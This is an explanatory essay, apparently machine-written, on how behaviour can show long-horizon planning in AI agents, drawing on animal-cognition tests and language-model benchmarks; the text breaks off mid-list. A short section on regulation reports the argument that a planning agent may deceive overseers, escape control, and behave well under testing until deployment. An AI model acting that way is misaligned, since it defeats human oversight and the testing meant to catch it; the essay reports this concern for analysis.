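# Evidence for long-horizon planning in AI agents from their behaviour

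## What planning is, and what behaviour can show about it

Planning is working out possible courses of action, judging them by what they would lead to, and acting on that judgement. Psychologists study it in people and other animals, and computer scientists have long written programs that do it. Planning is harder to study in AI agents built on neural networks, which now finish tasks of hundreds of steps, often without anyone having written a planning procedure into them. Such an agent may have looked ahead and chosen its steps for their later consequences, or it may have relied on habit, local cues or a procedure that someone gave it. To find out which, researchers usually start by watching what the agent does.

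Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is planning. Suppose two robots each walk one mile north every day. One does so because its goal is to reach the North Pole. The other has a program that contains only a rule to walk a mile north each morning, and nothing in it represents the Pole. On flat open ground they leave the same tracks, and the second robot also reaches the Pole in the end, so an onlooker could reasonably describe it as "heading for the Pole" too.

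The robots behave differently when something changes. Suppose a wide inlet cuts across the route and the only bridge is three miles back to the south. The robot bound for the Pole may turn round, walk away from its goal for three days, cross the bridge and go on. The habitual robot stops at the water's edge or walks in. Before the inlet, a thousand days of tracks would be no more use than one day's in telling which robot made them, because both robots go north on open ground with near certainty and each further day is equally probable for either.

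An *agent* is a system that observes a situation, acts, and observes again, over many steps. The habitual robot has a *reactive policy*, which is a rule, often learned, that maps the present situation to an action without considering future ones. A *greedy policy* takes whichever action looks best by an immediate score. A robot that always takes the step that most reduces its distance to the Pole is greedy, and it gets stuck at the inlet because the first step towards the bridge would take it further from the Pole. *Planning* means forming possible sequences of future actions, judging them by their predicted consequences, and acting on that judgement. *Execution* means carrying out steps that the agent, or somebody else, has already settled. The Pole-bound robot plans when it meets the water and picks the bridge, then mostly executes for the next three days.

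There are no sharp lines between these categories. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, sorts agents by how far ahead they look when deciding what to do. A non-planning agent does not consider the future. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, like a doctor who chooses a test and then a treatment. A finite-horizon planner that looks only one step ahead is called greedy.

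A *behavioural signature* of planning is a pattern in an agent's behaviour that is more likely if the agent plans than if it does not. The detour to the bridge is a weak signature, because a robot with the rule "at water, follow the bank until there is a way over" might also reach the bridge, without foreseeing anything. The more likely the detour is under this rival explanation, the weaker it is as evidence of planning. The evidence would be much stronger if the robot had a map and turned aside two days before the water came into view, since the bank-following rule would not predict that.

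### Three conditions for planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that suits agents whose workings nobody designed in detail. Under this definition, a plan is a sequence of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

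Bush and colleagues needed a new definition of planning because older ones assume too much about how the agent works. Geffner and Bonet (2013), in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, define planning as the "model-based approach to autonomous behavior", in which the agent's behaviour follows automatically from a model of its actions, sensors and goals. MuZero, a game-playing program, fits that description. It searches over a learned model of its environment and selects the actions with the best predicted long-run consequences. The search is written into its code, so nobody has to infer from its play that it plans. Bush and colleagues, however, were studying a network that had learned by trial and reward to solve Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and had no explicit model of the puzzle. They therefore still required the agent to predict the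 consequences of its actions, but not to do so in any particular way. Their definition is close to usage elsewhere. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and neuroscientists speak of selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

The habitual robot fails the first condition because it forms no plans. An agent that generated five routes and took one at random would fail the second because it would not evaluate its plans. An agent that ranked the five routes correctly and then walked north out of habit would meet the first two conditions but fail the third, which requires the plan to cause the behaviour, so that a different plan would have led to different behaviour.

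The definition also excludes *background planning*, which many people would call planning. Reinforcement-learning researchers use this term for when an agent uses a model of the world during training to learn a better policy. Once trained, the agent may act without any lookahead, much as a chess player can play a memorised opening without thinking ahead because others worked out the moves beforehand.

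Bush and colleagues thought behaviour could go only part of the way towards showing that an agent meets the conditions. Networks of the type they studied play Sokoban very well, and play it better with extra time to compute, as a planner should. But other mechanisms, such as complex learned rules of thumb, might produce the same behaviour in that environment, so they went on to examine the network's internal activity.

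Agents built on language models add a complication, because the model does not work alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates the agent proper (the model and the prompting that turns its outputs into actions) from the *harness*, the surrounding software that runs the control loop, executes tools, stores memories and retries after failures. A harness can tell the model to split the task into parts, or give it a task that is already split. Some of the forethought in the finished work then comes from the programmer who wrote the harness. According to Chen and colleagues, one of the most consequential open measurement problems in the field is how much of an agent's performance on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

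### Why the question matters

At least one proposal for regulation depends on whether a system plans. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. They worry that if people might at some point withhold such an agent's reward, it has a strong incentive to deceive them and get them out of the way, and that testing is unlikely to expose this tendency. An agent given a real chance to escape control may take it and succeed, while one that recognises a fake chance has reason to behave well until deployment. In an interview with Cohen, the podcast host Jakub Kraus read out the definition of such an agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one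 plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen granted that some systems meeting the definition would be harmless or even magnificent, but said that nobody yet understands how to make those. A regulator can apply the definition to a program like MuZero by reading the code. With a trained network, somebody has to infer whether it produces plans and ranks them, and an agent that can recognise a test might also conceal how far ahead it looks. Finding no sign of planning in a very capable agent is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't plan than the same finding in a small game-playing network. *Position* (2025) argues for basing the regulation of AI agents on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which are at least easier to observe.

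### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

People call a task or an agent "long-horizon" in at least three senses, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. The first is the number of dependent steps, those whose correctness depends on earlier steps. The second is human working time, the hours a skilled person would need. The widely quoted *time horizon* of an AI model uses this second sense. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. The third is *lookahead depth*, the number of future steps an agent considers before it acts.

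A task can take a long time, involve many dependent steps, or require lookahead, and a clerk's work shows how these differ. Copying 2,000 paid invoices into a spreadsheet, at half a minute each, takes about two working days, but no row depends on another and the clerk only has to think about the current invoice. If the clerk also keeps a running balance, each balance depends on the one above it, so an error in row 12 makes every later balance wrong. The task now has a long chain of dependent steps, but it still requires no lookahead. Lookahead matters when the clerk has a dozen unpaid bills with different due dates and late fees, and the account can't cover them all until the end of the month. Handling them might take only ten minutes and twelve payments, but paying a small bill today can leave too little for the rent next week, so a clerk who wants to avoid the worst fees benefits from thinking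 several payments ahead.

Even paying the bills does not require planning. A clerk who follows a good rule of thumb, such as "pay the bill with the largest late fee first", may do as well as one who works through the alternatives. Dependent steps and human working time describe the task, whereas lookahead depth describes what an agent does on it. An agent can therefore succeed at a task that rewards lookahead without having looked ahead.

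Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it needs. This measure is looser than a count of dependent steps, and the copying job would score high on it. They also warn against confusing a long horizon with a long context, which lets a model attend to a lot of text at once, or with long-term memory, which keeps information from one step or session to the next. Neither property makes a task long or amounts to planning. A model with a short context can get through a very long task if its harness keeps summarising as it goes.

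### Competence, goals and written plans

People most often use task success as evidence of planning, and much of the published work measures it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) notes that the more sophisticated real-world benchmarks for agents primarily measure task completion rates. A completion rate does not distinguish foresight from a remembered solution, and sometimes it does not even establish competence. Chen and colleagues cite findings that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, reflect weak tests or solutions leaked into training data. Failure does not rule out planning either, because an agent can plan carefully and still predict the consequences wrongly, look too few steps ahead, or make a mistake during execution.

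An agent can also have a goal without planning. The greedy robot at the inlet has a goal, in the sense that its score measures distance to the Pole and it chooses every step by that score, but it doesn't compare routes. So showing that an agent pursues a goal persistently, or returns to it after an interruption, doesn't show that it plans how to get there. An observer may also infer a goal from a long run of behaviour when the agent has no such goal, as with the habitual robot and the Pole.

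Written plans cause the most confusion about planning in language models, which produce them readily. A written plan is evidence that the model can produce plans, but it does not establish that the plan guided anything. The model may ignore an outline it has written. If it follows the outline, any planning went into the outline and the rest is largely execution. A model may also reason at length about the best strategy for a game before the first move and then respond to each position by a simple fixed rule, so that all its planning was over before play began. Planning can also leave no written trace. One model might hold a rough outline internally while writing a well-organised essay, and another might write a similar essay with no outline, choosing each heading because it seems to follow naturally from the last.

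### How plans differ

Plans differ in several ways, so whether an agent plans is rarely a yes-or-no question. A language model writing a ten-page document is one example.

- *How far ahead.* The model may have settled something about the next word, the next sentence, the next section or the whole document.
- *How specific.* What it has settled may be a vague theme, a list of topics, or a detailed order of points with the steps for making each one.
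- *How many options.* It may have a single continuation in view, or several that it compares.
- *Written or internal.* The plan may stand in the text, or exist only in the network's activity.
- *How consistent.* The model may decide once and keep to the decision, or decide afresh at every step. What people usually mean by good planning lies between these, a plan that lasts and that the planner revises when circumstances change.

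Carrying information forward is also different from working back from a constraint. A writer who notes a fact because it might be useful later is loosely preparing for the future. A poet who picks the rhyme before writing the line is doing something much closer to what the three conditions describe, because a later requirement shapes the earlier words.

Two studies can seem to disagree about whether a model plans when they tested different axes. Evidence that a network's activity carries information about the next several words is evidence of short-range anticipation, but not of an outline for the whole document. Behaviour is also more informative about some axes than others. The distance an agent looks ahead can show in its timing, as when the robot with the map turns aside before the inlet is in sight. Researchers can test consistency by disturbing the agent halfway through a task and watching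 whether it returns to its course. The number of options an agent considered is much harder to observe, because the rejected ones don't show in its behaviour. A robot that compared five bridges and a robot that thought of only one walk to the same bridge. Closing that bridge after they set out helps a little, since a robot that already has an alternative can turn at once, but a robot that replans quickly enough will look the same.

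## Criteria for telling planning from habit

Rats, jays and apes cannot tell anyone what they are planning, so psychologists infer this from their behaviour. They usually train an animal until an action is well established, then change what the action leads to and watch what the animal does before it can learn from the change. An animal that repeats whatever was rewarded in the past will carry on as before, while one that chooses actions by their expected results should adjust straight away. Experimenters have changed what a reward is worth, blocked the usual route to it, and given animals the chance to prepare for a need they do not yet have.

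Researchers who study learning by trial and reward distinguish *model-based* from *model-free* learners. A model-based learner chooses the best action using a model of what each action leads to. A model-free learner keeps only a running score of how well each action has turned out, updated after every reward. Psychologists call model-based behaviour goal-directed and model-free behaviour habitual. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) point out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that most laboratory tasks cannot separate the two, because both learners end up behaving in much the same way.

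### When a reward loses its value

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, a rat learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenters pair one of the flavours with illness, so that the rat no longer wants it. They then return the rat to the levers and record which one it presses. A model-based rat should favour the lever for the flavour it still likes, because it connects the other lever with pellets that now disgust it. A model-free rat should press both as before, because nothing has happened at the levers to change the good score each has from training.

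The levers deliver nothing during the test. Psychologists call this testing *in extinction*. If the pellets kept coming, even a model-free rat could learn by tasting them that one lever now gave unpleasant food, and it would switch. The test uses two levers because the illness or the missing pellets might make a rat press less overall, but neither would make it prefer one lever to the other.

According to Akam and colleagues, learned actions are at first sensitive to devaluation of their outcome but can become insensitive after extensive training under the right conditions. An animal may therefore choose an action for its outcome at first and later do it from habit, without getting any worse at it. The same could be true of AI agents, many of which train for much longer than rats do.

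A rat that passes the devaluation test meets part of the definition of planning given earlier, because it evaluates an action by its predicted consequence. But the rat only has to look one step ahead, from lever to pellet, so the test does not show that an animal can compare sequences of actions.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) turned this one-off test into a game that people can play hundreds of times. In each round the player chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to screen *a* 70% of the time and to screen *b* 30% of the time. Choosing B reverses these odds. On either screen the player chooses again between two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. The 70/30 split stays fixed, but the chances of a payout drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

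A planner works out what A and B are worth from where they lead. If V(*a*) and V(*b*) are the values of the best option on each screen, then:

- value of A = 0.7 × V(*a*) + 0.3 × V(*b*)
- value of B = 0.3 × V(*a*) + 0.7 × V(*b*)

Suppose both screens start at 0.5. The player chooses A, lands on screen *b* by the rare transition, and wins. The win raises V(*b*) to, say, 0.6. The value of A is now 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53, and the value of B is 0.15 + 0.42 = 0.57. The planner should therefore switch to B, which is the better way of getting back to screen *b*. A habit learner chose A and won, so its score for A goes up and it should choose A again. Each kind of player should lean as follows in the next round:

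| What happened in the last round | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Only rounds with a rare transition distinguish a planner from a habit learner. In a statistical analysis, a habit learner shows an effect of reward alone, while a planner shows an interaction, in which the effect of reward depends on whether the transition before it was common or rare.

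In the experiment by Daw and colleagues, 17 people played 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both habit and planning. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice whatever the transition, but there was also a clear interaction between reward and transition. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed a positive reward effect and 10 showed a positive interaction. In a fitted model that could mix the two strategies in any proportion, the median player was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. So even in a task designed to separate planning from habit, most people blended the two. An AI agent could easily do the same, and a test that only allows the answers "planner" and "not a planner" would miss this.

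Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning. Their *reward-as-cue* agent follows fixed rules: choose A after a reward on screen *a* or no reward on screen *b*, and choose B after a reward on *b* or no reward on *a*. These rules exactly reproduce the planner's column in the table. The agent can learn them by ordinary trial and reward, because the location of the last reward predicts which first choice is likely to be rewarded next. It never represents that A usually leads to *a*. The more refined *latent-state* agent estimates which screen is currently better and has a fixed response for each case. Its behaviour closely resembled a true planner's, even several rounds after an event.

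Akam and colleagues also found a simpler problem. The original game is so random that planning hardly helps: their simulated planner won 55.7% of rounds and their simulated habit learner 55.8%, against 50% for random choice. Experimenters who want animals to play therefore tend to make the game more predictable. Akam and colleagues did this by raising the common transition to 80%, leaving one option per screen, and having one screen pay out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the two swapping between blocks of rounds. The planner then won 64.9% of rounds and the habit learner 59.4%. But the habit learner now showed the planner's interaction, even though it ignored transitions. It tended to make the correct first choice when it already strongly preferred that option, and the same preference led it to repeat the choice in the next round. Correct choices also lead more often to rewarded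 common transitions and unrewarded rare ones, so the habit learner repeated its choice more often after those outcomes, as a planner would. Adding a variable to the analysis for whether the first choice was correct removes this false sign of planning.

An analysis that looks back more than one round can tell the reward-as-cue agent from a planner, because the agent's choices depend only on the round just finished, whereas a planner's also reflect earlier rounds. This analysis does not distinguish the latent-state agent from a planner, and Akam and colleagues could separate the two only by fitting models of both to the full record of choices. A better solution is to change the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. A fixed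 rule from the place of the last reward to the next choice then stops working, while a planner can adapt by updating its model.

The critique only slightly weakens the 2011 result, because experimenters generally tell human players how the transitions work, and the reward-as-cue agent produces only a weak interaction on the original game. The critique matters more for animals that have played for months and for neural networks that have trained on the same task for very many rounds, since both have had plenty of opportunity to learn such rules.

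### When the usual route is blocked

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats exploring a maze build a "cognitive map" of it, which lets them find their way when conditions change. A maze that he and Honzik described in 1930 shows what a good detour test requires. It had a short, a medium and a long route to the food, and the short and medium routes joined before reaching it. If the experimenter blocks the short route before the junction, the rat's best alternative is the medium route. A barrier beyond the junction blocks the medium route too, so the rat should go straight to the long one. A rat that has only learned to prefer the routes in a certain order will try the medium one next and run into the same barrier.

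This criterion is stricter than checking whether an animal gets around an obstacle. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, reports that chicks with no prior experience can detour around a barrier by moving away from the thing they want. That rules out a learned habit and a greedy rule of always moving closer, but the chicks could still be following an inborn routine for barriers, like the robot that follows the bank until it finds a bridge.

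An agent can also pass a detour test without planning if it knows the right move from every position. Similarly, a driver in a town with a signpost to the station at every corner can recover from any wrong turn without picturing the route. Rats in a new maze have not had time to learn the right move from every position, but a network trained on millions of routes may have.

### Preparing for a need not yet felt

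A hungry animal that looks for food may be planning, or it may only be responding to its hunger. The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* holds that non-human animals cannot act for a need they do not currently have. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test for this based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, which she cannot eat because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the *spoon test*, an animal must obtain something now that will be useful only later and in another place.

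Raby and colleagues (2007) tested western scrub-jays, which store food in the wild. The jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. When the researchers then gave them nuts in the evening, the jays stored more of them in the room without breakfast. In a further experiment, each room had its own kind of breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each room the kind of food it would otherwise lack. This makes it less likely that they were only hiding food in places they associated with hunger. Critics replied that the behaviour might come from a specialised adaptation for storing food rather than a general ability to plan.

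Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tried to answer that objection by giving ravens two tasks for which they have no natural predisposition: opening a box with a stone of the right size, and giving a person a token in exchange for food. Five ravens took part, four in each task. They learned to use the stone in five trials and to exchange the token in 35, and also learned that certain other objects were useless. Later, in a different place, they could take one object from a tray holding the useful one and three useless ones. The box or the person appeared 15 minutes later.

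The ravens chose and used the stone in 11 of 14 trials on average. In the exchange task, they picked the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 78% of the tokens they picked. Every raven took the right object on its first trial in each task, which Kabadayi and Osvath regard as evidence against habit, since the birds had not yet experienced a delay followed by a reward. After a 17-hour delay, the ravens still succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token.

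Another experiment added a small piece of food to the tray, so that a raven had to pass up a treat to get something better later. The ravens chose the stone or the token about 73% of the time, and 100% of the time when they could use it almost at once. Kabadayi and Osvath infer that the birds took the delay into account and did not just value the object for itself.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the raven study, along with an earlier study of tool-saving by orangutans and bonobos, using a learner that cannot imagine the future at all. The learner stores two sorts of number. One, written *v*, is the value of doing behaviour B in situation S. The other, *w*, is the value that a situation has acquired because good things tend to follow it, as a click becomes rewarding to an animal that has often heard one just before being fed. If B leads from S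 to a new situation S′, and *u* is the inborn value of S′ (high for food, zero for a token), the learner updates both numbers:

- change in *v*(S→B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]
- change in *w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

Here α is a learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. In the exchange task, taking the token leads to the person, and giving it to the person leads to food worth 6. If the sight of the person starts with no value, the first exchange raises it to 1.2 and the second to 2.16. The value of taking the token starts at 1 and soon begins to rise too. Ignoring the small costs Lind attached to each behaviour, it is close to 6 after 35 exchanges, compared with 2 for the small treat. So the simulated raven takes the token from the tray because training has made taking it valuable, and the coming exchange plays no part in the choice.

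This also explains success on the first trial, because the necessary learning had already happened in training. Lind explains the difference between the two experiments with treats in a similar way. The one without a delay came last, after many more rewarded trials, and a correct choice in it led to food immediately. When Lind removed *w*, the learner could no longer reproduce the results. Ruling out only the simplest kind of habit is therefore not enough to show planning.

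Lind's simulation did not match the real ravens exactly. It did worse with the stone, and it almost never took the treat instead of the token, whereas the ravens did so in about a quarter of trials. Lind concludes only that associative learning remains a possible explanation for the ravens' results. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study of chimpanzees and orangutans, also acknowledges that after so much training, the apes may have picked the right object simply because experimenters had rewarded them for it so often. Lind proposes testing without rewards, as in outcome devaluation, so that the animal cannot learn the answer during the test.

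### Carrying the criteria over to language models

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to apply this tradition to language models. Momennejad and colleagues adapted prompts from experiments on people, including tasks with changed rewards and blocked routes, and checked that the tasks were not in the models' training data. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, Bard and the first version of Claude. The models solved some tasks with simple structures, but on others they invented paths or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the idea that language models can plan "out of the box". All eight models are long out of date, so CogEval's method is now more useful than its scores.

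One proposed explanation for the models' failures is that they did not grasp how the places in a task relate to one another. That explanation looks weaker for larger, more recent models. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the text left unstated. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They mostly stored each relationship as a separate link and combined links when a question required it, rather than building one overall map. Planning also requires combining links, but the models did not have to choose any actions, so this is evidence for only one component of planning.

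Several recent studies have used detours. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a test of a network that writes out a route move by move. At each step, with 75% probability, the researchers replaced the network's move with the legal move it had given the lowest probability, provided the goal stayed within reach. The network still stopped at the goal in 63.6% of 10,000 trips. It made an illegal move in 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place in the rest.

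It is hard to tell from the detour test whether the network plans. Its successes show that it had not memorised whole routes, since routes this strange would not have been in its training data. But a network that had learned a good move for every combination of position and goal would recover just as well without planning. The failures are also ambiguous, because the forced moves made trips unusually long. Positions at least 40 moves into a trip with at least 20 still to go made up 32.3% of those in the detour test, against 0.4% in ordinary data. The network may have lost its way because such positions were unfamiliar, whether or not it could plan.

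*From Memories to Maps* (2025) gives a reason to take the "good move for every position" explanation seriously. The paper trained a transformer to find rewards in navigation tasks, then looked for signs that the model chose its moves using information about the places between its position and the goal. The model often reached the goal, but the paper found no sign that it relied on planning a path.

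Language models do worse as detours get longer. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a benchmark of text-based grid worlds since extended to newer models, measures a detour by how many more actions the best plan takes than would be needed in open space. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of problems with a detour of at most three actions but only 5% of those with seventeen or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 5%, and Kimi-K2.5 from 88% to 29%. None of these is now its developer's latest model. An agent that heads for the goal along a fairly direct corridor, and has few other methods when there isn't one, would show this pattern. But problems with long detours also have long solutions, and *LLM-BabyBench* does not separate the two, so an agent that plans well but makes occasional mistakes would also show some decline.

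A maze with a nearby goal and a short detour avoids much of that difficulty. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) describes tests of models that solve a maze by generating a video of someone walking through it. In its "decoy" mazes, the goal is one square away but on the other side of a lake, and walking around takes four or five steps. The most common failure, at 55%, was that the figure walked straight into the lake. Since the models could handle other paths of this length, the result suggests a greedy preference for what looks close. Among these studies, this failure is the closest equivalent to a robot walking into the inlet.

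Other work adapted from animal research is less relevant to planning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) draws on Tolman's finding that rats learn about a maze even when it contains no food. Language models improved somewhat at mathematics after training without rewards. When the researchers then introduced rewards, the models ended up slightly better than ones rewarded throughout. This shows learning without reward, but not whether the models use what they learned to look ahead. *CheeseBench* (2026) turns a range of rodent experiments into text-based grids and describes its scores for real rodents as order-of-magnitude reference points, so small differences between model and rodent mean little.

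Outcome devaluation needs some redesign to work with a language model. A model that reads "the left lever's pellets are now worthless" can avoid the left lever just by following the sentence. A harder version would change the value of something several steps away. For example, an agent might have often ordered parts from two suppliers. It then learns, from an unrelated message, that customers no longer accept a product that can only be made with one supplier's parts. If the agent changes its next order before any complaint or failed sale comes in, it has connected the order with a fairly distant consequence. Swapping which supplier is affected, and keeping the message the same length, would help rule out a reaction to the wording.

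### Injected failures in language-model agents

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose criteria meant for language-model agents from the start. They would score an agent's whole run on five properties: sensitivity to context, consistency over time, coordination between tools or kinds of input, adaptation to feedback, and monitoring of its own progress. They define adaptation as revising a strategy in response to feedback within a single session, and connect it with planning. They treat repeating the same call after an error as model-free behaviour, and recognising the type of error and switching strategy as model-based behaviour.

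The test is to insert errors of syntax, capability and meaning into the results that tools return to the agent, and to see whether the agent responds differently to each type and revises its plan. A simple score would be how often the agent tries a different approach after one fails. Upreti and colleagues have not yet run such a benchmark, and their profiles of different kinds of agent are illustrative estimates.

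This criterion is weaker evidence of planning than the psychological tests it draws on. An agent can switch after an error by following a learned rule such as "if permission is denied, try another tool", and the harness may contain the same rule in ordinary code. Repeating a call can also be right when a server is briefly down. Upreti and colleagues accept that behaviour alone only roughly indicates which component is responsible. Their method would provide better evidence about planning if the disturbance came earlier. Suppose an agent learns at step 5 that a tool it will need at step 30 has been withdrawn. A planner may change its approach at step 6, whereas an agent that only reacts to errors will carry on until the call fails at step 30.

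The table sets out what each criterion can and cannot establish.

| Criterion | What the subject must do | Rival explanation it excludes | Rival explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | Turn away from an action once its outcome loses value, without new feedback | A score for each action built up from past rewards | Looking one step ahead, without comparing longer sequences |
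| Two-step task | Switch its first choice after a reward that followed a rare transition | Repeating whatever led to a reward | A fixed rule from the place of the last reward to the next choice, unless the transitions sometimes reverse |
| Blocked route | Take a suitable alternative on first meeting the barrier | A memorised route, or always moving closer to the goal | A known good move for every position, or a routine for getting round barriers |
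| Future need (spoon test) | Get something now that is useful only later and elsewhere | Acting on a present need | Value that the object gained in training, or a specialised instinct |
| Injected failure | Change its approach to suit the type of error | Repeating a fixed routine regardless of feedback | A learned response to each type of error, or one written into the harness |

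## Success where one wrong step ruins the task

Devaluation and detour tests change something and look for a resulting change in behaviour. Another common argument for planning relies on success alone. If a task is long and one wrong step ruins it, an agent that keeps completing it is probably not succeeding by luck, and may well be planning.

Suppose the robot bound for the Pole comes to a stretch of broken sea ice. Ten times it must step onto one of two floes, and each time the floe it leaves drifts away behind it. One floe of each pair leads on to the next pair. The other breaks up a few hours later, and the robot sinks. The floe that reaches further north always looks better, but half the time it is the one that breaks up. If the robot gets across, the argument that it looked ahead goes like this:

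1. The task has many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.
2. The agent cannot undo an early mistake.
3. The right step is often not the one that looks best at the time.
4. The agent succeeds more often than a policy without foresight could.
5. Therefore, the agent probably looks ahead.

Researchers can check the argument's claims about the task by studying the task. The comparison with a policy that lacks foresight is harder to check, because such a policy could be anything from random choice to habits built up over years of practice.

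### What makes a mistake fatal

One mistake can ruin a task because the agent can't undo it, or only because the scoring is strict. *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies* (Walker, 1994) gives an early example of strict scoring. It simulates pairs of agents furnishing a two-room house by talking to each other. Each room takes four pieces of furniture, and each piece is worth some points. In the Standard version, an invalid step, such as placing a rug the agents have already used, loses only its own points. In the Zero-Invalids version, a single invalid step makes the whole plan worthless.

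Walker also varied the size of the agents' working memory and the way they talked. In one style, an agent states an obvious consequence of each agreement. For example, after agreeing to put Bill's green rug in the study, it adds that Bill no longer has the rug. This made agents with small working memories do worse in the Standard task, but it helped agents with fairly small memories in the Zero-Invalids task, because they were less likely to forget which pieces they had used.

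The strict rule therefore rewarded agents for rehearsing facts, which has little to do with looking ahead. Success on a task that one wrong step ruins shows that an agent avoided mistakes, but it may have done so through good memory or careful checking as much as through foresight.

In the Tower of Hanoi, which appears in much of the recent debate about language models, one wrong step also ruins the task only because of how people score it. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The player can always undo a legal move by returning the disk, so no legal move makes the puzzle unsolvable. A single error ruins the attempt when a grader asks for the full list of moves and rejects any list that contains an illegal one.

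The Tower of Hanoi also doesn't require foresight. A well-known rule solves it: move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who knows the rule and the right direction can solve a puzzle of any size while thinking only about the current move.

Mistakes can't be undone in Checkers Jumping, just as a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban can't be pulled back out. Red pieces start on the left and blue pieces on the right, with one empty space between them, and the player has to swap the two sides. A piece can slide forward into the space or jump over one piece of the other colour, but it can never go back. With two pieces on each side, a player who slides one red piece into the space and then slides the other red piece up behind it has lost, because no piece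 can move. Looking one move ahead avoids this trap, but so does the rule "jump whenever you can", so irreversible moves make foresight useful but not necessary.

### How much one success is worth

An agent that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Success on a long task therefore looks impressive, but it doesn't show why the agent's mistakes are so rare.

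How strongly a success supports planning depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the result is under one hypothesis as under its rival. Suppose a robot that plans picks the right floe 95% of the time, so it gets past all ten pairs in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its attempts. The greedy robot always takes the more northerly floe, which is right half the time, so it gets across in 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, of its attempts. A single crossing is then about 600 times as probable if the robot plans as if it is greedy.

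A third robot doesn't look ahead either, but it has learned from crossing a lot of ice that dark, wet ice tends to break up. If this heuristic is right 90% of the time, the robot gets across in 35% of attempts, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7. The table shows how quickly the evidence for planning weakens as the robot that doesn't plan gets better at crossing.

| Rival's accuracy at each choice | How often the rival gets across | Likelihood ratio for one crossing |
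|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 613 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 21 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 1 |

So success on a task that one wrong step would ruin is strong evidence against luck and greedy choices, but weak evidence against a good heuristic. Anyone who makes the argument has to say which alternative explanation they are arguing against and how well an agent of that kind would do. They can calculate this for an agent that chooses at random, but for a learned heuristic they usually have to train an agent that cannot look ahead and see how far it gets.

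Making the task longer helps a little. With fifty choices instead of ten, the planner is about 15 times as likely to get across as the robot that is right 90% of the time. But the planner now gets across in only 8% of its attempts, so the researchers will see few successes. If the heuristic is as accurate as the planner, making the task longer won't help tell them apart.

Making the more attractive floe the wrong one every time doesn't help much either. The greedy robot would never get across, but a robot could learn to take the less attractive floe and would always succeed.

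### Tasks with built-in traps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built several rival policies and measured how well each did on the same tasks. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links join things such as people and places. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to the birthplace, choosing which link to follow at each step. The researchers always supplied a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer, so missing facts could not explain a failure. The tasks were short, and many questions needed only one to four moves.

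Wang and colleagues kept the language model the same and changed only the rule for choosing a move:

- *Single step* takes the move with the best immediate score.
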